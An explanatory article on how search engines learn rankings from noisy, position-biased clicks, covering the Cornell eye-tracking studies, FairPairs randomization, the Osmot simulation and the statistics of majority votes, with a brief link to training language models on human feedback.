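# Learning from noisy and biased clicks, and what it shows about training on human feedback

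## How search engines learn from clicks, and how clicks mislead

A search engine answers a query with a ranked list of results, and users click on some and ignore others. These clicks are a form of implicit feedback, which is evidence of what people want that comes from their behaviour rather than from ratings they were asked to give. Engines log the clicks, and engineers use the logs to train the software that ranks later results. But people click carelessly, favour results at the top of the list, and usually decide from a title and a short summary, before they have seen the page. Software that treats every click as a vote for a result will learn these habits along with people's preferences.

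Some of these errors cancel out once enough people have searched, but others remain however large the log grows. Researchers in information retrieval have worked on telling the two kinds apart since the early 2000s. Developers of language models, who train their systems on people's comparisons of answers and on users' reactions in chat, now face the same problem.

### Ranking functions and relevance judgments

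A ranking function takes a query and a document and returns a score, and the search engine shows the documents with the highest scores first. Scoring every page on the web would take too long, so an engine typically picks out candidates with a fast, simple method and applies the slower ranking function only to those. The function computes the score from measurable features of the query and the document, such as how often the query's words occur in the title, how long the document is and how many other pages link to it. Engineers can set the weight of each feature by hand. In learning to rank, a training algorithm sets the weights from examples, and each example needs some indication of relevance, which is how well a result meets the need behind a query.

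One source of that indication is human judges, who read a query and a document and assign a grade. Niu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models*, describe one of the most widely used public collections of these grades, from Yahoo. It holds 29,336 queries and about 710,000 documents, and each query-document pair has 700 features and a grade from 0 to 4. Even with only about 24 documents per query, grading them all at one a minute would take nearly 12,000 hours. Judges also have to guess what the searcher meant by a two-word query, and their grades go out of date as pages and events change.

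Researchers also use judges' grades to measure how good a ranking is, usually with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). In its common form, each result contributes its grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a grade counts in full at rank 1 and for half at rank 3. Researchers add up these contributions and divide by the sum for the best possible order, which gives a score of at most 1. For example, three results with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order, have a sum of 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order (3, 2, 0) gives about 4.26, so nDCG is about 0.94. The worst order (0, 2, 3) scores about 0.65. Researchers often count only the top of the list, and write nDCG@5 for the first five results.

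Clicks cost far less than grades from hired judges. Niu and colleagues point out that a search engine can collect clicks at scale without disturbing anyone's search. Unlike grades, clicks also come from the person who needed the information.

### What Google does with clicks

The most detailed public account of how a large search engine uses clicks comes from the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. In its opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) repeated its 2024 finding that user data is "a critical input that directly improves [search] quality" at every stage of the search process. The data include which link a user clicks, how long the user hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly the user comes back from a page.

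The court described three systems that depend on such data:

- Navboost aggregates queries and clicks on web results. One witness called it "just a giant table". Google trains it on 13 months of data from users worldwide, which is as much as Bing, Microsoft's search engine, receives in more than 17 years.
- Glue is a larger log that includes the Navboost data. It adds the user's location and type of device, the other features on the results page (such as maps and images), and how long the user stayed there.
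- RankEmbed is a deep-learning model that matches queries and documents by meaning, even where they share few words. Google trains it on a portion of 70 days of search logs together with scores from human raters.

RankEmbed, one of Google's ranking models, suggests that a search engine can improve without training on more clicks. According to testimony cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, it gives better results than earlier ranking models although Google trains it on a hundredth of the data. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president of search, testified that it helped particularly with "long-tail" queries, which are rare or unique and so leave few clicks to learn from. Google still uses human judgments in the training as well.

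The value of extra click data to a competitor is less certain. The court cited an economic study which estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate on desktop computers from 23.5% to 24.8%, and noted that the gain might be larger on phones, where Bing is much weaker. However, the study measured quality by counting clicks, so it cannot show how much of the gain would come from results that served people better.

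The court found that Google does not use click-and-query data to pre-train its base Gemini language models. Google had considered doing so but decided the benefit did not justify the cost. For search, however, the court concluded that click data mattered enough to competition to require Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors. Google does not have to share the models themselves or the human raters' scores.

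European regulators have reached a similar view. A decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines, including each result's position on the page, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Without the position, a competitor could not tell whether a result drew clicks because users preferred it or because it was placed high on the page. Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, as Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports. In the American case, the federal appeals court in Washington has scheduled arguments for January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

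### Four errors in clicks

Clicks can depart from relevance in several ways, and the remedy for one does not necessarily work for another.

- *Click noise* covers errors in clicking that do not depend on where the engine shows a result. Example: a user looking for a train timetable clicks on a hotel page by mistake.
- *Position bias* means that results near the top get more clicks because more people look at them. Example: the best recipe stands at rank 8, and few people scroll that far.
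- *Trust bias* means that people who have looked at a result are readier to click it because the engine placed it high. Example: a reader has doubts about a medical page but clicks it anyway, since it came first.
- *Selection bias* arises because nobody can click a result that the engine never shows. Example: a new page never makes the list, so the log contains no evidence for or against it.

### The examination hypothesis and two click models

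To separate these errors, researchers need an account of how a click comes about. Most begin with the examination hypothesis, which Niu and colleagues trace to work by Richardson and colleagues. A user clicks a result if, and only if, the user examines it (looks at it) and judges it relevant. If the two events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(judged relevant)

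The first factor may depend on the result's position and the page layout, but the second is supposed to depend only on the query and the result. "Judged relevant" means that the result seems relevant to the user from its title and summary, since the user has not yet opened the document. A misleading summary can therefore lead a user to click on an irrelevant document, even if the formula holds exactly.

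The examination hypothesis treats the probability of a click as the probability that the user looks at a result, multiplied by the probability that the user judges it relevant. Position bias affects the first probability. Selection bias is the extreme case in which the user never sees the result, so the first probability is zero and no calculation can recover the second from the clicks. Trust bias violates this simple form of the hypothesis because a result's position also affects how relevant the user judges it to be. Click noise doesn't depend on position, but it means that users sometimes click results they judge irrelevant or skip results they judge relevant.

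The click log does not record which results the user looked at. The user may have seen an unclicked result and rejected it, or never seen it at all, and researchers have had to track people's eye movements to observe the difference directly. A click model instead estimates which results the user saw, based on an assumption about how people read the page.

The position-based model, which Niu and colleagues credit to Craswell and colleagues, makes the simplest assumption, that the chance of a user examining a result depends only on its rank. Every result at rank 3 has the same chance of being seen, whatever the query and whatever results appear above it. An engine then needs to estimate only one examination probability per rank.

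In the cascade model, the user reads from the top down, clicks the first result that seems relevant, and stops. The chance that a user reaches a given rank therefore depends on the results above it. If 30% of users would accept the first result and 50% the second, then 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of users reach the third. If only 10% would accept each of the first two, 81% reach the third. The position-based model can't represent this difference because it assumes that the chance of a user seeing a result depends only on its rank.

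The two models also lead to different conclusions from the same log. Suppose a user clicks the third result and nothing else. Under the cascade model, the user must have seen and rejected the first two, and the log holds no evidence about the fourth. Under the position-based model, the user may have missed the first two and may have seen the fourth.

Neither model fully describes how users behave. The cascade model cannot account for a user who clicks twice, so Guo and colleagues extended it into the dependent click model, in which users may continue down the list after a click. Niu and colleagues also describe a comparison-based model, in which users compare two or three neighbouring results before choosing. The chance of a click on one result then depends on how good its neighbours look, so the simple product no longer holds.

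### A worked example

Take two results for the same query, and let relevance stand for the share of people who would judge a result relevant if they looked at it. Result A has relevance 0.3 and stands at rank 1, where every user examines it. Result B has relevance 0.6 and stands at rank 3, where one user in three examines it. The examination hypothesis gives their click rates:

- A: 1 × 0.3 = 0.30
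- B: 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.20

B is twice as relevant as A but gets two thirds as many clicks. More data makes this worse, because chance becomes less likely to put B ahead. If 100 users see the list and their clicks on the two results are independent, there is roughly a 4% chance that B gets more clicks than A. With 10,000 users that chance is almost zero, and the log gives very precise estimates of the click rates, 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, that rank the results in the wrong order.

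Naive click training, which treats raw clicks as relevance judgments, would therefore tend to keep A on top. A would keep its larger audience, and the next log would contain the same error. If we knew that one user in three examines B, we could divide B's click rate by 1/3 to recover 0.60. Inverse propensity weighting is based on this idea.

Now remove the difference in position and add carelessness. Suppose that every user examines both results, and that people click a result they would have no use for 10% of the time:

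- A: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37
- B: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

The order is right. The gap between the two has narrowed from 0.30 to 0.27, so the engine needs somewhat more clicks to be sure of the order, but every additional user helps. This does not depend on the particular numbers. If people click irrelevant results with probability e and skip relevant ones with probability m, a result of relevance r has a click rate of e + (1 − e − m) × r. That rate rises with r as long as e + m is less than 1, which means people are more likely to click a relevant result than an irrelevant one.

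Careless clicking has to affect both results equally, or it can put them in the wrong order. If A had an enticing summary that drew clicks from half of the people who had no use for the result, its click rate would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. That is just above B's 0.64, so the order would be wrong again, even without position bias. Collecting more clicks does not remove this uneven noise, just as it does not remove position bias, and an engine cannot detect the noise from the results' ranks.

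An engine can still use raw clicks to compare two rankers fairly, provided that neither gets better positions. Interleaving does this in a live test by combining results from both rankers into one list, which users see as an ordinary results page. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranker goes first, and each then adds its highest result that is not yet on the list. The engine credits each click to the ranker that supplied the result, and the ranker with more credited clicks over many searches wins. People still look more at the top of the list, but this favours neither ranker because the coin tosses share out the top places. Interleaving does not correct for enticing summaries, so a ranker that prefers them can win with results that people regret opening.

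## Watching what people look at before they click

Researchers at Cornell University recorded students' eye movements on Google's results page to find out which results people see before they click. Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004) published the first measurements in *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) then compared clicks with the opinions of human judges, and secretly reordered Google's results to see how people would react.

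### How the studies worked

The participants were Cornell undergraduates, most of whom took part for extra course credit. Each answered the same ten questions, starting from Google with any query they liked. Five questions required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five required finding a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students knew that the researchers were studying how people search, but not that the study focused on the results page.

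A camera followed each student's pupil and the reflection of light from the cornea, and software used these to work out where the student was looking. Eyes move over a page in quick jumps, with pauses of about 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in what they see. The researchers counted a result as viewed if the student's eyes paused at least once in the area around its title and summary. A server between the students' browser and Google logged the clicks and removed the advertisements.

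Joachims and colleagues recruited 34 students for the first phase and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 29. Granka and colleagues report 36 and 26 for what appears to be the same experiment. The students were young and searched often, so they were probably more skilled than the average user.

### What people viewed and clicked

In data covering 397 queries, Granka and colleagues found that students took 7.78 seconds on average to choose a result. The students spent almost equal time looking at the first two results and much less on the third, but their clicks were far less even. A later group, which saw Google's normal order, clicked the first result on 36 of 85 results pages and the second on only 7.

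Only the first five or six results fitted on the screen, and the results below them got much less attention. Ranks 6 to 10 got roughly equal attention, because students who scrolled tended to look at everything there. The chance that a user examines a result therefore depends on the layout of the page as well as on rank.

Joachims and colleagues also recorded which results each student viewed before clicking. Each row of the table covers clicks at one rank, and each column shows the percentage of those clicks for which the student had first viewed a particular result in the top six.

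| Clicked rank | Viewed 1 | Viewed 2 | Viewed 3 | Viewed 4 | Viewed 5 | Viewed 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6 | 56.8 | 30.2 | 17.3 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 90.5 | 47.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 73.9 | 82.6 | 95.7 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 81.8 | 63.6 | 100.0 | 18.2 |
| 6 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 72.7 | 81.8 |

People mostly read from the top down, as in the cascade model, but they skipped some results and, before clicking a result, often glanced at the one below it. The eye tracker also missed some looks. When students clicked the first result, they almost certainly saw it, but the tracker recorded a look in only 90.6% of those cases.

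### Swapping the top two results

The first result might get more clicks simply because Google usually puts the best result there. To test this, the researchers ran a second phase with 22 new students, 16 of whom gave usable eye-tracking data. Six of the 16 saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected any change to the results.

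Human judges compared the summaries without knowing the order in which the students had seen the results. The table counts the pages on which a student clicked only one of the top two results.

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
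| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

In Google's order, the better result got 19 of 20 clicks when it came first, but only 2 of 7 when it came second. The swapped lists put Google's own top choice second, and in those the better result got 15 of 16 clicks in first place and 7 of 17 in second. This helps to rule out the explanation that the second result in Google's order lost clicks because it was only slightly better in those seven cases.

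The 2005 paper concluded that users had substantial trust in Google's ranking. A longer analysis, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), concluded only that position influenced clicks, and offered trust as a likely reason. The eye-tracking data support the more cautious conclusion. In the first phase, the tracker recorded a look at the second result before only 57% of the clicks on the first. Even allowing for missed looks, many users clicked the first result without considering the second, which is position bias and not trust bias. The experiment shows that the two biases together have a strong effect, but not how much each contributes (a later section covers the mathematics of separating them). The counts in the table also come from only 11 people, so the statistical tests, which treat every page as independent,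 probably overstate the certainty.

### Reversing the whole list

Students who saw the reversed list noticed that the top results were poor, though they did not suspect a trick. They looked further down the page, and the average rank of the results they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

Even so, they clicked on worse results. Joachims and colleagues had judges rank the summaries from best (1) to worst, and the clicked results had an average rank of 2.10 in the normal condition and 2.45 in the reversed one. The researchers called this quality-of-context bias, meaning that whether people click a result depends partly on how good the other results are.

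This could happen even if people kept the same standards. Someone who reads from the top and takes the first acceptable result will find a very good one in a normal list and a barely acceptable one in a reversed list. Either way, an engine that counts each click as one vote will give too much credit to mediocre results that appeared among worse ones.

### Clicks as comparisons

Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is poor evidence that a result is relevant in absolute terms, but better evidence that the user preferred it to another result. They compared this to the theory of revealed preference, in which economists infer what consumers value from their choices among the available options.

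Suppose a search returns seven results and the user clicks the first, third and fifth. The user probably saw the second result and passed over it, so the third is probably more relevant than the second. By the same reasoning, the fifth is probably more relevant than the second and the fourth. In general, a clicked result is taken to be preferred to every unclicked result above it. This rule doesn't show how the three clicked results compare with each other, and it gives no information about the sixth and seventh, which the user may not have seen.

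The rule accounts for both biases the researchers had found. If users tend to trust the ranking, passing over a high result is a sign that they did not want it. Because the rule compares only results on the same page, the page's overall quality matters less.

Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, added a rule for users who click the first result but not the second. Since people usually look at both, the rule takes this as a preference for the first. (The same paper also draws preferences from several queries in a row, which the next section covers.)

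To test the rules, the researchers checked how often the resulting preferences matched a judge's. The judges compared summaries in the first phase, and both summaries and the pages themselves in the second. The table leaves out ties, so random guessing would score 50%.

| | Summaries, first phase | Summaries, second phase | Pages, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two judges | 89.5% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
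| Clicked result over unclicked results above | 80.8% ± 3.6 | 83.1% ± 4.4 | 78.2% ± 5.6 |
| Clicked first over unclicked second | – | – | 63.4% ± 16.5 |

The rule that a clicked result is better than the unclicked results above it did nearly as well as a second judge, and just as well on the second-phase summaries. Its accuracy on summaries did not change significantly when the researchers changed the ranking. It was 88.0% in the normal condition, 79.6% in the swapped one and 83.0% in the reversed one. Accuracy was lower for the pages than for the summaries, which makes sense because users had seen only the summaries when they clicked. Joachims and colleagues warn that preferences from the same query are not independent, so the true margins of error may be wider.

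The rule about the first two results did much worse. The margin of error for its accuracy includes 50%, so it may be no better than guessing. One likely reason is that many users who clicked the first result had not looked at the second. Even accuracy above 50% would not show much, because this rule always agrees with the engine's order, and that order is usually right. For a similar rule, the researchers calculated that users who blindly clicked the first result every time would produce preferences with 62.4% accuracy.

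### Why a learner might reverse the list

The more accurate rule has a serious flaw because it only produces preferences for a lower result over a higher one. A learning algorithm could satisfy all of them by reversing the order the user saw.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who type a query want result A and 10 want result B, and that the engine shows A above B. Everyone reads down the list and clicks the result they want. The 90 clicks on A produce no preferences, because there is nothing above A to skip. The 10 clicks on B produce 10 preferences for B over A, although A is the better first result. More searches would add more preferences for B and still none for A.

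Most of the individual preferences in the Cornell study matched the judges' opinions, but the rule usually records nothing when the engine has already put two results in the right order. The training data therefore consists mostly of the engine's mistakes, and the algorithm may learn to treat a low position as a sign of quality in itself.

Radlinski and Joachims raised this problem in *Query Chains* and prevented it with a constraint. Their ranking function gave each document points for its place in the original ranking, and they required those points to be positive. The algorithm could move a document up only with enough evidence about that document and the words in the query. This works well if the original ranking is reasonably good, but it makes a poor ranking harder to improve. It also does not add the missing evidence.

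### Swapping neighbours at random

A better solution is to collect evidence in both directions. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, proposed a method called FairPairs, which makes small random changes to the list:

1. The engine divides the results into neighbouring pairs. It chooses at random whether to start with the first result (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) or the second (2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on).
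2. It swaps each pair with a probability of 50%.
3. If the user clicks the lower result in a pair, the engine records one vote for that result over the one above it.

No result moves more than one place, so users hardly notice a difference. Over many searches, each result in a pair appears in the lower position half the time, and the engine compares how many clicks each gets there. FairPairs ignores clicks on the upper result because users who click a result are more likely to have looked at the one just above it than the one just below.

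Suppose half of all users in the earlier example never look at the lower result. In 100 searches with A on top, 10 people want B and 5 of them find it, so B gets 5 votes. In 100 searches with B on top, 90 people want A and 45 of them find it, so A gets 45 votes. Position bias has halved both totals, but A still wins.

Radlinski and Joachims proved that the more relevant result in a pair will get more votes on average, under two assumptions. The first is that clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which documents they are. This fails if, for example, users skip a relevant page because they already know it. The second is that users are less likely to click the bottom result when the engine swaps a pair and puts the less relevant result there. The better result now above it might encourage them to keep reading, so the proof requires any such effect to be smaller than the loss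 of clicks from having a worse result at the bottom.

The researchers tested the method for about three months on the search engine of arXiv, an online archive that then held about 350,000 academic articles. Users entered 44,399 queries and did not know about the experiment. The researchers had no human judgments of these results, so they sometimes moved the result at rank 50 into the top eight, assuming it was usually less relevant than the results there. As expected, users clicked the lower position in a pair less often when it held the result from rank 50 than when it held an original top result. A better result above did make users slightly more likely to click the one below, but the effect was small enough for the second assumption to hold.

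The test also showed that FairPairs can confirm a ranking as well as contradict it. When the researchers combined the data for the top three results, the votes favoured the engine's original order. But a result from rank 50 is an easy case, so the test gives less evidence about whether the method can separate two results of similar quality.

With enough votes on every pair of documents, a learning algorithm that minimizes errors on those votes will find the perfect ranking, if its ranking function can express it. Swapping neighbours cannot supply all those votes, because it never compares a document far down the list with one at the top. Radlinski and Joachims suggested occasionally inserting random documents, which would also reduce selection bias. FairPairs also does not correct for enticing summaries, because a summary moves with its result and attracts clicks in both positions.

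### What later studies found

Data from working search engines support the main laboratory findings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) reports that clicks on the Cornell library's search engine followed a similar pattern across the top ten results. On arXiv, users clicked the fifth result for about 5% of queries. When the researchers moved the result at rank 50 to first or second place, users clicked it more often than they clicked the fifth result.

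*An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* examined how position bias harms users. When the researchers placed the right answer low on the first page, people took longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular website. This was partly because they rarely looked at the lower results. The Cornell students had looked further down when the list was reversed, but people evidently do not look far enough to make up for a bad ranking.

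According to research by Agichtein and colleagues, cited in the 2007 Cornell article, combining the clicks of many users can give more accurate preferences than treating each click separately. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) reused the data from the 16 students in the second phase. They took the list from a student's first query on a question and moved every result the student had clicked, including those from later queries, to the top. By the judges' grades, the new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The clicks also improved the list in the swapped and reversed conditions, but with only 16 students, the result needs confirmation from a larger group.

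## A simulation of careless and trusting searchers, 2005

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims replaced searchers with a computer model so that they could change one habit at a time and measure how much their search engine, Osmot, still learned. The Cornell experiments had recorded how a few dozen students read a results page, but they did not show how well a search engine would learn from people who were much more careless or trusting than those students. Radlinski and Joachims used a model because researchers cannot make real searchers commit twice as many mistakes, and people soon leave an engine whose results get worse.

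Osmot, named after osmosis, runs on top of an ordinary search engine, logs what users type and click, and reorders the results based on what it has learned. By 2010 it was open-source but still in beta, according to *Search engines that learn from searchers* (2010), an article from Cornell University.

### Query chains

People often need more than one query to find what they want, so Osmot groups queries into query chains, each a series of queries from one person looking for the same thing. For example, a user of the Cornell library's search engine typed "NDLF" to find the National Digital Library Foundation, and got only old meeting notes that mentioned it. Clicks on that page couldn't identify a better result because the page didn't contain one. But if the user then tries other words and clicks a good result, that click is also evidence about what the first query should have returned.

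Osmot puts two queries in the same chain if they come from the same internet address within half an hour. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims checked this rule against five weeks of library searches that they had grouped by hand, and the rule was right for more than 90% of pairs. A trained classifier did only slightly better, so they kept the simple rule.

Osmot draws preferences from a chain with six rules. Two of them are familiar from the eye-tracking research: a clicked result beats the unclicked results above it, and a clicked first result beats an unclicked second. Two more apply the same comparisons to the earlier query in the chain, since the user presumably wanted the same thing both times. The last two compare results from different pages:

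- If the user clicked something on the earlier page, a result clicked later beats every unclicked result on the earlier page, down to one place below the last click.
- If the user clicked nothing on the earlier page, a result clicked later beats the top two results there.

Suppose the first query returns A, B and C, and the user clicks B. The second query returns D, E and F, and the user clicks D. For the first query, Osmot records that B beats A and that D beats A, C and E. For the second, it records that D beats E. It records no preference between B and D because the user clicked both.

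Judges who read the pages agreed with 84.5% of the preferences from the rule for pages without clicks, almost as often as they agreed with each other (86.4%), but with only 68.0% of those from the rule about earlier pages with clicks. Joachims and colleagues later found that the second rule's accuracy also depends on the order of the results. Measured against judgments of the summaries, it was 84.5% for students who saw Google's normal order but only 54.6% for those who saw the list reversed, which is hardly better than guessing. One possible reason is that users who click on the later page can no longer see the earlier results and have to compare them from memory. The rule for pages without clicks scored at least 80% in every condition. A user who leaves a page without clicking, and then finds something with another query, gives strong evidence that the first page's top results were poor.

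### How Osmot learns a ranking

Osmot's ranking function is linear, so it scores each document by adding up weights. Of these weights, 28 depend on the document's place in the original ranking, with one for each rank from 1 to 10 and one for every fifth rank from 15 to 100. A document receives the weight for every listed rank from its own position down, so the top document receives all 28, the fourth receives 25, and a document outside the top 100 receives none.

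Each of the other weights links one word with one document and applies when the query contains that word. These weights let Osmot learn that a page answers a query even if the page does not contain the query's words. At the Cornell library, the largest positive weight linked the misspelling "lexus" with the page for Lexis-Nexis, a research database. The original engine had returned nothing for that query. Four of the five most negative weights lowered the meeting notes in the rankings for "ndlf".

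A ranking SVM (support vector machine) sets the weights. For each preference for document A over document B on a query q, it tries to satisfy

score(A, q) ≥ score(B, q) + 1 − ξ

where ξ is the shortfall, which is zero if A leads by at least 1. The SVM minimises half the sum of the squared weights plus C times the sum of the shortfalls. The first part keeps the weights small unless the data support larger ones, and C, which was 0.1 in the simulation, sets how much the shortfalls matter.

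When preferences conflict, the SVM behaves much like a majority vote. Suppose that n people compare A and B, that k of them prefer A, and that A's score is higher than B's by s. As long as s is between −1 and 1, the total shortfall is

k(1 − s) + (n − k)(1 + s) = n − (2k − n)s

If more than half of the people prefer A, a larger s reduces the shortfall, so the SVM puts A ahead. If fewer than half do, it puts B ahead.

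The researchers required every rank weight to be positive, which kept the SVM from reversing the whole list. In the simulation the minimum weight was 0.01, which guaranteed the top document a lead of 0.28 over a document from outside the top 100. This gave individual documents little protection against a few mistaken clicks. If the rank weights stay at the minimum and the query has a single word, two more votes for the lower document than for the top one are enough to reverse their order. At the library the minimum was 1, so the guaranteed lead was 28.

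Osmot had already improved search results for real users. Radlinski and Joachims trained it on 9,949 library queries and 7,429 clicks, which produced 120,134 preferences, and used interleaving to compare it with the original ranking. Over about 1,200 queries, users favoured Osmot's results for 32% of them and the original results for 20%, with no difference for the rest. Users also favoured Osmot over a version trained without query chains, by 17% to 13%. But those results came from one library, and the simulation could cover a much wider range of behaviour.

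### The simulated searcher

The simulation first generates a collection of documents. Each topic is a random set of words, and each document takes its words from one or more topics, or from none. A document's relevance to a topic is the topic's share of the document, so a document about a single topic has relevance 1 to it, and a document divided equally between two topics has relevance 0.5 to each. The researchers therefore know the exact relevance of every document, which they would not know in a real collection.

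Each simulated searcher wants documents on one topic. The program gives the searcher a random amount of patience, up to 5, and a random threshold between 0.375 and 0.875 for how relevant a summary must look to deserve a click. The search then goes as follows:

1. The searcher types a query made of words from the topic and reads the results from the top.
2. At each result, the searcher estimates its relevance from the summary. The program draws this estimate at random, with values near the true relevance the most likely. To make searchers more careless, the researchers spread the estimates more widely.
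3. If the estimate is not above the threshold, the searcher moves on and loses patience equal to the difference. A result that looks useless is more discouraging than one that nearly passes.
4. If the estimate is above the threshold, the searcher glances at the next summary. If that one looks substantially better, the searcher moves on to it without clicking.
5. Otherwise the searcher clicks and learns the page's true relevance. A fully relevant page ends the search. Any other page costs 0.5 in patience, plus 1 minus its relevance.
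6. When patience runs out, the searcher gives up half of the time, and otherwise tries a new query on the same topic.

For example, a searcher might have a patience of 1.4 and a threshold of 0.6. The first summary looks 0.2 relevant, which reduces the searcher's patience by 0.4, to 1.0. The second looks 0.7 relevant and the third looks no better, so the searcher clicks the second. The page's actual relevance is 0.5, which reduces patience by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, to zero. Osmot records a preference for the second result over the first.

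The simulated searchers' glance at the next result comes from the eye-tracking study, and their pattern of looks and clicks resembled the students'. But similar averages do not confirm every step of the simulation, because quite different rules could produce the same share of clicks at each rank.

### Four levels of noise

In the first round, 4,000 simulated searchers used a simple ranking that compares the words in the query with those in each document. Radlinski and Joachims measured quality by the relevance of the best document among the top five results for the first query of each chain. This relevance averaged about 75%. They then trained Osmot on the clicks, let simulated searchers use the new ranking, and repeated the process with the new clicks.

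They repeated this at four levels of noise. Since they knew every document's true relevance, they could measure what share of the first-round preferences were wrong, leaving out pairs of equally relevant documents. It was 5%, 11%, 18% and 48% at the four levels. The ranking improved at every level, but less when there was more noise. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds of training.

Retraining in rounds also helps with the one-sided evidence from the previous section, where 90 of 100 people wanted result A, but with A on top the clicks produced only 10 preferences, all for B. A learner trained on those preferences will put B on top. In the next round, the 90 people who want A have to pass over B to reach it, which produces 90 preferences for A. If the learner combines both rounds, A wins by 90 to 10. If it uses only the latest round, it will put A back on top, but the next round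 may then favor B again, and the order may keep alternating indefinitely.

The researchers also varied how ambiguous the words were. In the main collection, each word belonged to two topics on average. Osmot learned faster when no word belonged to more than one topic, and it still performed well when the average was three.

### Which level is realistic?

To judge which noise level was closest to real life, Radlinski and Joachims went back to the eye-tracking study. They took the pairs of results that Osmot's rules would compare and found that two human judges disagreed on which was better about 14% of the time. If the judges were equally reliable and never made the same mistake, each would be wrong about 7% of the time. They put a judge's error rate at 7 to 14%, depending on how independent the two judgments were, and concluded that their medium noise setting was probably realistic.

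This is weak evidence about clicks because it measures the errors of judges, who had more time and information than searchers reading summaries. A direct comparison of clicks with judgments suggests more noise. The judges disagreed with 15% to 37% of the preferences inferred from the students' clicks, depending on the rule used to infer them. Even if the judges were wrong 7% of the time, independently of the students, roughly 10% to 34% of the preferences would still be wrong. The 18% setting may therefore be as realistic as the 11% one.

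Measuring disagreement between judges also misses the mistakes they share. If both prefer the same well-written but inaccurate page, they count as agreeing, so the true error rate could be higher than 14%.

### Learning when 48% of preferences are wrong

At the highest noise level, the simulated searchers effectively ignored the summaries when deciding what to click. Osmot could still learn something from them because of when they stopped.

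A searcher who clicks carelessly still sees the true relevance of the page after opening it. If the page is fully relevant, the search ends; otherwise, it may continue. The last click in a chain is therefore more likely than the others to be on a fully relevant document. This click also produces the most preferences, because Osmot compares it with the unclicked results above it and with those from earlier queries. Together these effects made 52% of the preferences correct.

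Without this effect, the share would probably have been below 50%. Most of the rules place a lower-ranked result above a higher-ranked one, and the original ranking was better than chance, so random clicks would more often reverse a correct order than an incorrect one.

Radlinski and Joachims warned that some of the improvement might be an artifact of their setup. Their simulated searchers never mistake a poor page for a good one after opening it, and never search again to make sure after finding a good one. Real people do both. They also settle for a page that is good enough, or abandon a search because they are interrupted. If people stopped for reasons unrelated to relevance, Osmot could learn much less from the last click, and the accuracy of its preferences might drop below 50%, in which case more data would make the ranking worse.

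### How many votes correct a small majority

A 52% share of correct preferences is enough if there are many of them and their errors are independent. With n independent votes, each with a probability p of being right, the expected number of right votes is pn and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). The chance that the majority is right is then approximately

Φ((p − ½)√n / √(p(1 − p)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a coin toss settles ties.

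With 100 votes at p = 0.52, the expected number of right votes is 52 and the standard deviation is about 5, so the majority is right only about 66% of the time. With 1,000 votes, the expected number is 520 and the standard deviation is about 16, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. With 10,000 votes, the expected number is 5,200 and the standard deviation is about 50, so the majority is wrong only about 3 times in 100,000. The majority becomes more reliable because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

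The calculation fails if people make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, everyone gives the same answer for every pair of results, and that answer is right for 52% of the pairs. The majority of ten thousand votes is then right 52% of the time, the same as a single vote.

In a more realistic, mixed case, each vote has a 55% chance of being right for nine pairs in ten. In the tenth pair, the worse result has an enticing summary, and each vote has only a 25% chance of being right. The average is again 52% (0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 25%). The table shows how often the majority would be right in each case.

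| Votes per pair | Independent errors, same chance for every pair | One pair in ten has an enticing summary | Everyone makes the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 66% | 76% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 52% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 90% | 52% |

With 100 votes, the mixed case looks better than the independent one, because most pairs are slightly easier. But its accuracy stops at 90%, and further votes only strengthen the engine's wrong rankings of the remaining pairs. Whether more data will help therefore depends on whether the errors concentrate on particular results, as well as on the overall error rate, which was 48% in the simulation.

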